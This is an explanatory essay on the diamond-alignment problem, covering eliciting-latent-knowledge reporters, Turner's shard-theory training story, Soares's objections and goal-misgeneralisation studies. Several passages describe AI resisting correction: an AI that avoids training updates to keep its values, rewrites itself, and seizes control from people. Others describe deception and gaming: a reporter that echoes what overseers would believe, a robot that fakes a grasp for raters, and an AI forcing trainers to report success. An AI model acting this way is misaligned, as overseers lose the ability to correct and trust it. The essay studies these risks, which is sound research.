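The owner trains a second program, the reporter, to extract this knowledge. It reads the internal state of the prediction model and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the correct answers in cases they can judge, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator finds what the prediction model represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and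 gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters give the same answers in the first two rows, so training on such cases can't distinguish them. Cases like the third could if they were labelled correctly, but the people supplying the answers can't recognise them. If such cases get into the training data, they make things worse. Suppose thieves fooled the people in 20 of 10,000 examples, so that the supplied answer was "yes" when the diamond had gone. The direct translator's answers would differ from those 20 and the human simulator's would match all 10,000, so training that rewards matching the supplied answers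 would favour the simulator.

This turns ontology identification into a training problem. The prediction model's internal state corresponds to the mass of unlabelled numbers that Arbital's programmer couldn't read, and the direct translator is the missing function that finds diamonds in it. Nobody has to write that function by hand, but the difficulty is getting training to produce it when another function fits the same data at least as well. The commenter's objection has much less force against this version, because nobody specifies a model of the world or says what a diamond is. The example still uses a diamond in a vault because everyone knows what it means for the diamond to be there, so disputes about values can't explain why the answer is hard to get.

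### Why not choose the simpler reporter?

The human simulator has to model how a person watches a video and forms beliefs. That sounds much more complicated than reading off where the diamond is, so a preference for short programs might favour the translator. But a comment under the post *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggests that the translator may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated prediction model, in which case a strong simplicity requirement could rule out the translator.

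Suppose a program that simulates the owner takes 50 million bits, and one that translates from a fairly simple prediction model takes 5 million. The translator is shorter. But if a better prediction model uses concepts so unfamiliar that translating them takes 500 million bits, the simulator is shorter. A preference for the shorter program would therefore stop working once the AI no longer thought much as people do, possibly without any visible change in the training results. The simulator could also be much shorter than it appears, because a model that predicts scenes with people in them may already represent what they believe.

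A more cautious approach is to seek a reporter that never answers "yes" wrongly, even if it sometimes answers "no" when the diamond is there. If a method always produced such a reporter and always settled at least one new case, someone could add that case to the training data, run the method again, and repeat until the reporter answered everything correctly.

That seems too good to be true. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where the information would have come from. If the correct answers in some difficult cases depend on human values, and the original data contained only answers to objective questions about easy cases, then the data didn't contain those values. A commenter replied that the values might have come from the assumption that a true boundary exists between "yes" and "no".

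Another comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives a short argument against the method. Two settings can have the same labelled easy cases but different correct answers in a new case. For example, people in one setting might count carbon-14 crystal as diamond while people in the other don't, and none of the labelled stones contains carbon-14. A reporter trained on the labels can't distinguish the two settings. If it must never answer "yes" wrongly, it has to answer "no" in both, which is wrong in one of them. So no method can be both perfectly safe and complete, because the data don't determine the answer.

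Extending this reasoning reveals a problem for any safe method. For any set of labelled cases, there is a rule that matches every label and gives "no" for everything else. A reporter that answered "yes" only when every rule fitting the labels gave "yes" would therefore never answer "yes" to a new case. Its designers have to exclude some rules as unreasonable, and they can't determine which ones from the data.

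Sometimes they would have to know what people want from the thing. Suppose a surgical robot rebuilt a pet dog as its exact mirror image. Every organ would work, and a vet who asked only whether the dog was healthy would say yes. But the dog would starve, because the molecules in its food would have the wrong handedness for its body. A mirror-image diamond would be just as good as the original. A reporter that extended "healthy" to mirrored dogs as readily as "diamond" to mirrored stones would be making a serious mistake, although the geometry is the same in both cases.

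A reporter could still be useful without answering every question. It might answer only those settled by the labelled cases, their logical consequences and a few weak assumptions. That could be nearly enough for a diamond maximiser. An agent that built only what certainly counted as diamond would lose almost nothing, because ordinary carbon-12 crystals are the least doubtful case and probably the best use of its carbon. It could ignore carbon-14 and amorphous films. It would still need a reporter that could detect the photograph in front of the camera, because an agent fooled by the photograph would make no diamonds.

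### Testing a reporter, and using one as a goal

A simulated vault would allow a direct test. The experimenters would always know where the simulated diamond was, but the people supplying answers would see only the camera's pictures. The experimenters could train a reporter on cases those people understood, then test it on cases with a hidden photograph. If it answered "no" in the test cases, it would be tracking the diamond, at least in that simulation. If it answered "yes", it would be tracking the pictures or the people's opinions.

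For the diamond maximiser, the test would need another stage, similar to the later versions of Arbital's toy problem. After the reporter passed, the experimenters would replace the prediction model with one based on different physics and train a new reporter without giving it any new kinds of answers. If the new reporter still found the diamond, that would be evidence that the training method could preserve a goal through an ontology shift. A test with one fixed prediction model can't provide that evidence, however many hidden photographs it includes.

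Even an excellent test score wouldn't make a reporter safe to use as a goal. In a test, the experimenters supply the hidden photographs, but an agent that chose whichever plan got the most confident "yes" would be searching for the reporter's mistakes, even if it had no wish to deceive. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Someone who searches can often find a change to a picture of a cat that is too small to see but makes a classifier call it a dog. Researchers have made classifiers more resistant, and with some of them, searching for an image that the classifier will call a dog produces a picture that looks like a dog to people too. With a reporter that robust, a search for "diamond in the vault" would lead to real diamonds. But the reporter would have to be robust even to ways of hiding a theft that no thief has thought of, because the agent might think of them.

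## Could ordinary training produce an AI that values diamonds?

Yudkowsky asked for a program written by hand. Developers now rarely give an AI its goals that way. They reward it for behaving as they want, and it acquires whatever goals the training produces. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, describes how such methods could lead to an AI that makes a great many diamonds. Turner made up the details to show that nothing obviously blocks this route, and did not offer them as a forecast. He counts the AI as a success if it makes a lot of diamonds, even if it wants other things too and doesn't maximise diamond.

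The story relies on shard theory, an account of how people and trained networks come to have values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. Turner's example is someone who wants pretzels only when there is a bag of them nearby. On this account, reward strengthens whatever influences led to the rewarded action, and the agent isn't necessarily trying to get reward. If a baby happens to turn round, sees some juice and drinks it, she becomes more likely to turn round in future when there is juice behind her.

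### From a concept of diamond to an AI that protects it

The AI starts as a large network that learns to predict pictures, text and other data, and so forms concepts of the things in them. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in a simulation. The data include more diamonds than usual, and some of the people walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis when he expects the network to form a concept of diamond much like ours.

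Next, the developers put the robot near a diamond and reward it for approaching. Each reward makes the actions before it more likely, but the network could learn to base those actions on different features of its situation. Because the network already represents the presence of a diamond, a small change is enough to produce the rule "if a diamond is near, move towards it". A rule based on something the network doesn't yet represent would need larger changes, so Turner expects training to produce it less readily.

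Other simple rules would fit too, such as "go to gems" or "go to shiny objects". To weaken them, the developers swap the diamond for other things and penalise the robot for approaching. They use a sapphire to weaken a pull towards gems, a white shiny object to weaken a pull towards shine, and another kind of small object to weaken a pull towards small things. The developers can also look inside the network for the features that respond to diamond, then design scenes in which only those features separate the rewarded cases from the rest. They do this early, before the AI knows it is in training, so it can't fake a liking for diamonds to protect some other goal.

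The developers then make the AI more capable by giving it harder tasks. It progresses from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real-world mazes, and every task ends with a diamond and a reward. It also acquires other shards, such as a liking for games and for power, but diamonds are present whenever it gets a reward, so the diamond shard should grow strongest. When the developers offer it a choice between two certain diamonds and a 50 per cent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average, they penalise it for taking the certain diamonds and reward it for taking the gamble. This pushes it towards caring about how many diamonds it gets.

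The AI keeps learning about the world during training, so a more advanced concept could replace its concept of diamond. Turner expects the old concept to survive because decisions based on it already earn the reward, so a new concept would add little.

Eventually the AI understands its own training. It predicts that some updates would make it care less about diamonds, which would lead to fewer of them, so it avoids those updates. It can test changes on a copy of itself and go back to an earlier version if its values drift.

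It also has to settle conflicts between its shards. For example, a pull towards looking at diamonds might make it visit one nearby and miss a brief chance to obtain 100 others far away. It would do better overall to obtain the 100 first and visit the nearby one afterwards. So the AI rewrites itself to act on one consistent set of preferences, in which diamonds have the largest share. In the story, the AI also takes control of the world from people, which Turner allows because the only aim is diamonds.

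### Why the story contains no definition of diamond

Nobody in the story specifies how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count, and Turner thinks nobody needs to. The AI approaches things more strongly the more they activate its concept of diamond, so it heads for typical diamonds. A smarter version with the same diamond shard would aim for a future full of typical diamonds. Turner points out that some people come to value diamonds without an exact definition or very precise rewards.

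An AI that wants typical diamonds has little reason to make borderline materials such as amorphous carbon. But what it values might not quite match Yudkowsky's definition. One commenter expected such an AI to prefer cut and polished stones to giant slabs of pure diamond, because the people training it would think of diamonds as works of art. That AI would still make the diamonds Turner asked for.

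A more serious worry is that the AI might find something that activates its concept of diamond more strongly than any diamond does. Turner answers with an example about friendship. You could look for whatever would most convince you that you were spending time with friends, but you can predict that you would end up daydreaming alone. So if you want to see your friends, you have a reason not to look. Likewise, an AI that wanted diamonds would reject a plan to activate its concept of diamond with something else.

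This is convincing for an agent that can foresee the trick. But another commenter asked how such a trick differs from ordinary hard thinking, since an agent that considered every possible plan and chose the most appealing one would find the tricks too. Turner called this a good question and was confident there is a difference. His answer seems to work only for an agent that doesn't search every plan. He expects training to produce that kind of agent, but Yudkowsky's unbounded maximiser does search every plan.

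Turner listed five questions he couldn't answer:

1. Is shard theory broadly right about AI?
2. How can developers make sure that the AI forms a concept of diamond?
3. How can they make sure that a diamond shard forms?
4. How can they make sure that this shard keeps its influence once the AI can think about itself, so that other shards don't remove it?
5. How can they avoid a catastrophic ontology shift as the AI comes to understand itself?

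The last question is about a different kind of ontology shift than the discovery of nuclei. An AI might start out thinking of itself as a robot, then learn that it is a program running on many computers at once. If it valued being near diamonds, it would have to work out what "near" now meant, and a better definition of carbon wouldn't help.

Turner thought the questions about forming the concept and the shard were easier to study, because they concern early training and researchers can experiment on weaker AI systems. Preserving the shard's influence would probably require a better theory of how values form. He thought all five questions looked like normal research problems, unlike finding a scoring rule that a superintelligence can't exploit.

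### Soares's reply

Nate Soares replied in October 2022. He argued first that training an AI only on diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If the developers add environments that require thinking, he argued, the rewards will also strengthen goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

Turner answered that his tasks do require thinking, and that developers could put a diamond at the end of almost any difficult task with a clear finish. He accepted that the AI would also acquire other shards. The outcome would then depend on how strong those shards are compared with the one for diamonds.

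Soares also expected the AI to value things that merely correlate with diamonds. It might want glittering things or stones cut in a certain style, or want to be close to diamonds rather than want them to exist. Turner asked why these values would replace a diamond shard instead of existing alongside it. He still called this one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong, but thought fairly simple measures might prevent it. The concern about closeness applies to his design, which rewards the robot for approaching diamonds. One commenter suggested rewarding it for the total amount of diamond around it instead.

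Readers compared this with evolution, which shaped people to have descendants but gave them a mixture of other desires, such as for sex and for their children's safety. One reader argued that the mixture works well enough, since most educated people in rich countries still have children. Another replied that people have fewer children as education and income rise, partly because contraception separates sex from reproduction. If each generation is smaller than the last, a family line eventually ends. This seems to be fair evidence that a mixture of related desires can drift from its original target when new technology arrives. But unlike evolution, Turner's developers can look inside the AI they are training and set up contrast cases.

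Soares's third objection was that the AI might not settle on diamonds once it reflected on its values. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet stop after thinking it over. Likewise, a strong diamond shard doesn't guarantee that an AI will end up wanting diamonds. Soares thought the outcome would be very sensitive to how the AI resolved its internal conflicts, and that whatever best satisfied its scattered goals would probably not be diamond.

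Turner replied that an AI whose decisions mostly depended on getting more diamonds would not adopt preferences that led to fewer. In his view, a liking for mockery can lose out to kindness because the two conflict directly, whereas likings for diamonds and staples conflict only over materials and energy. The AI could therefore satisfy both, perhaps by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

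His argument works if the diamond shard controls how the AI rewrites its preferences, but whether it would is disputed. One reader expected the shards most closely tied to planning, such as a drive to do science or gain power, to have the most influence. A person who reflects on a craving for ice cream may treat it as a quirk to plan around rather than a fundamental value. The AI might treat its liking for diamonds the same way if diamonds were only what it found at the end of each task and played little part in the thinking that got it there.

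### When the trainers make mistakes

Another commenter thought most of Turner's story was right but saw a fatal flaw: the contrast cases depend on the trainers never mistaking something else for diamond. If the trainers do make mistakes, training will strengthen a shard for "what the trainers take to be diamond" more than a shard for diamond, just as wrong answers about the vault favoured the human simulator. In Turner's story, though, the mistakes shape the AI's motives directly.

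Turner had allowed for some mistakes, which he thought would gradually weaken the diamond shard but do little harm if they were rare. A second commenter doubted that a network would easily learn how its rewards came about. Networks often memorise exceptions instead of finding the complicated process that produced them. People don't usually end up valuing the activity of their own reward circuits either, even if they are neuroscientists who know about those circuits.

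The first commenter replied that the AI needn't understand the whole process, because it could pick up a simple pattern in the mistakes. In an earlier experiment, people had trained a simulated robot to grasp a ball by judging what they saw on camera. The robot learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people's error was simple and depended on the camera angle. If Turner's trainers were fooled mainly by one kind of glass, their mistakes would follow a simple pattern too.

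The second commenter then suggested that training would produce many slightly different diamond shards, and that the mistakes would distort only some of them. This would help if a low rating from any one shard were enough to reject a plan. But the shards would come from the same trainers and data, so if one shard overrated a plan, most of the others might too.

### Do values learned early last?

In Turner's story, the AI must come to value diamonds before it is clever enough to understand its training, and then keep that value as it learns more. So he assumes path dependence, meaning that what a network learns early affects what it learns later. A commenter under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* said the story relies mainly on this assumption and doubted that it holds for very large networks. Each update changes a larger network less, so the network may strengthen every explanation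 that fits the rewards, as an ideal reasoner would, instead of building on whichever one came first. The commenter added that larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore path dependence.

The commenter also thought it too good to be true that training would fall short of ideal reasoning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason for the method to fail. He thought effective learning processes might well have useful properties, since some people seem to acquire good values through their own learning.

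Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, shows why relying on early values is risky even if they last. He considers a hypothetical AI with one learning process for its beliefs and another that keeps adjusting its desires to fit the reward more closely. If the second process runs for too long, the desires become over-sculpted, and the AI wants whatever triggers the reward, including the trainers' errors. A diamond AI in this state might force its trainers to report that it had made diamonds.

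Stopping the adjustments early avoids this but leaves the desires under-sculpted. What the AI wants may then depend on accidents of training, such as which desire it learned first. Byrnes gives Turner's AI as an example of an agent that limits its own adjustments. He compares this with his own decision never to try cigarettes, so that he wouldn't become addicted. He expects most advanced AIs to protect their desires like this, though not all, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older.

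Even stopping training very early may be too late, because an AI can learn the wrong desire first. Byrnes suspects that an AI would learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", since getting caught has an immediate effect that the AI can observe. Similarly, an AI might learn to value glitter before diamond, because every picture shows the glitter but not the arrangement of the atoms.

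Byrnes thinks a bigger danger of under-sculpting is that the AI has to apply an old concept to situations unlike any in its training. Concepts are bundles of associations that shift as the AI learns. A person faced with a strange moral question can go back to the feelings behind the concept and ask how the new case seems. An AI that has stopped adjusting its desires may have nothing similar to go back to. One reader was less sure, since language models such as Claude Opus already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions picked up in training.

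One hope is to give the AI a concept so exact that it would apply clearly in any future. Byrnes knew of no such concept that was also safe for a powerful AI to want single-mindedly and useful for protecting the world from other AIs. The diamond problem doesn't require safety or usefulness, and diamond is more exact than "human flourishing", so diamond may be the easiest case. But Turner's AI learned its concept of diamond from pictures and human behaviour rather than being given a formula. If it discovered a physics without atoms, it would still need a way to apply that concept in the new physics.

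### What trained agents have pursued

Experiments with simple games have shown that an agent can stay competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), their test for goal misgeneralisation has two parts. The agent's behaviour must look more like that of an agent with a goal than one without, and it must earn little of the intended reward, though they never formally defined how little.

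In 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers could send it to a different place by changing a few of the numbers inside the network that tracked the cheese. This fits shard theory fairly well, since the network had tendencies to go to both the cheese and the corner, and the situation affected which one it followed. It also shows how a network can learn to pursue a correlate of the intended goal alongside the goal itself.

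In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when training can leave such a correlate in place. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. When the cheese is there, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour, so only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish the two goals.

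The usual training method maximises average reward, so rare mazes hardly count. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 1,000, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.999, more than a slightly clumsy mouse that looks for the cheese and earns 0.998 in every maze.

| Mouse | Average reward in training | Largest shortfall in any maze |
|---|---|---|
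| Runs to the corner | 0.999 | 1 |
| Looks for the cheese | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Training on average reward favours the mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. If training accepts any agent whose average reward is within some margin of the best, and the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than that margin, it can accept an agent that pursues the corner perfectly. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it assumes nothing about which acceptable agents training tends to find.

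They compared this with training that minimises regret, which is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible agent. For a policy π in maze θ, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where V is the expected reward. An adversary picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, so it keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to follow it. If the adversary always finds the worst mazes and training gets within a small margin of the ideal, the agent's average reward will be within that margin of the best in any new mix of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but sometimes still produced agents that pursued the wrong goal.

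Turner's contrast cases serve the same purpose as the adversary, except that developers choose them by hand. A sapphire is like a maze with the cheese outside the corner, because the correlate fails in both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results support Turner's view that developers can remove a correlate by training on cases where it fails. But they assume that developers can create such cases and reward the right behaviour in them. That is reasonable for sapphires, but developers couldn't do it for a fake that nobody can detect, or for an ontology shift that depends on unknown physics.

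*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether early goals persist. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape in small mazes. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and another 96 learned one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects drawn from a set of 24. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs, for nearly three million runs in total.

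The agents might have behaved erratically, since no maze in this training had contained two objects. Instead, most of their choices fitted a simple rule in which each object has a score, s, and

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the agent should choose A about 73 per cent of the time when it chooses one of them. Brown and Young left some pairs out when fitting the scores, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of those pairs.

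The agents still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them, which supports Turner's assumption about early values. But they usually gave shape more weight than colour, so an agent trained to reach a red cross would tend to prefer crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes. The reward for reaching the red cross doesn't favour shape over colour.

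When two successive goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the goals could therefore change what an agent ended up preferring. If Turner's robot valued diamonds first, it might develop weaker preferences for other things later. But if it first learned to like shiny things, later rewards for approaching diamonds might mainly strengthen that liking. Turner's contrast cases are meant to prevent this, but they would have to come early enough.

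These were small networks choosing between coloured shapes, so the results don't show whether path dependence fades in very large ones. The networks also had no way to protect their own values. But Brown and Young did develop a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using only a few variables to represent what the agent values. It predicted well, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. Turner hoped that developers could find a schedule of rewards with predictable results, and the method is a modest step towards that.

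DreamerV3, an AI that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, avoids the difficulty that interested Yudkowsky, though it may seem closer to Turner's story. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it learned without examples of human play. It had to collect wood, make tools and dig for iron before it could mine a diamond, and it earned rewards for items along the way. This is impressive planning, but a diamond in Minecraft is whatever the game's code records as one, and the reward comes from the same code. Nobody has to recognise a diamond, glass can't be scored as one by mistake, and no discovery about the game's physics can change what counts as one.

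### Was maximisation the right problem to set?

In December 2022 Turner added a note to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* stressing that the story does not aim at a diamond maximiser. He thinks making an agent whose final goal is a single quantity like diamond would be extremely hard and "anti-natural". Training gives agents many context-dependent values, as growing up does for people, so an agent that cared only about diamond would be an odd first target. He thinks the same applies to human values. A successful AI might help people and have other goals too, without maximising some perfect measure of what people want.

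In his answer to Soares, he wrote that MIRI should not have chosen this problem. He also objected to assuming hypercomputation, the power to compute things that no ordinary computer could, however large. He thinks this assumption encourages people to imagine an agent that searches every plan for the highest score, and that such agents are nearly impossible to align. Yudkowsky's version assumed a finite computer, which isn't strictly hypercomputation, but the computer was large enough to encourage the same idea.

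Turner was responding to Soares's point that the story addressed a different problem from the one MIRI had set. Soares described the original challenge as building an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, even in an unrealistic setting, because anyone who could do that would have learned how to direct powerful thinking at a chosen target. By that standard, an AI that made some diamonds but spent most of its resources on other things would be only partial progress. Soares doubted that Turner's training would teach anyone how to aim an idealised agent, even if it worked a little.

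He later explained that he did not expect real AIs to have a separate component where a goal could be inserted. He expected the first advanced ones to be messy collections of parts, with behaviour that depended on how those parts ended up working together. The diamond problem was meant to draw attention to how hard it is to build a mind organised around a chosen goal.

Turner compared his approach to the advice "use deep learning" for computer vision. That advice doesn't explain how a trained network recognises a cat, but it is useful to anyone who wants a program that does. He would count a training plan as progress if it would plausibly lead to an AI that made large numbers of real diamonds. The comparison is a good defence of his story as engineering, but it doesn't fully answer Soares's point, because a developer can test a vision program on new pictures and fix it, while an AI that protects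 its own values may not allow a second attempt.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more broadly against agents with a single goal. He argues that nobody could write a complete utility function for the real world, because too many things interact. An agent that judged every step by its effect on one quantity would also have far too many possibilities to consider. Even a chess game of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. A paperclip maker trying to remove every obstacle would have to plan for termites, meteorites and nesting birds, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would introduce rust. Living things cope because they have many partly conflicting values, which direct their attention to what matters. Heylighen thinks language models absorb something similar from human writing.

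Yudkowsky's problem assumes an enormous computer, as Shannon did for chess, so the number of possibilities isn't an obstacle and this part of Heylighen's argument doesn't count against the thought experiment. Applied to real machines, the argument would also rule out successful chess programs. These have one goal and beat every human player without examining every sequence of moves, because they learn or are given shortcuts that serve that goal. The real world is far messier than chess, and having several values may well help an agent cope with it. But the need for shortcuts doesn't show that an agent must have several final goals.

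Turner and Soares disagree less than their argument suggests. Turner's AI eventually combines its shards into a single stable utility function that covers more than diamonds, and Soares expects a superintelligence to end up oriented around a particular goal. They disagree about whether developers could predict that goal from the rewards used in training. Brown and Young can make roughly this kind of prediction for agents that choose between coloured shapes, but those agents never reflect on their preferences or rewrite them.
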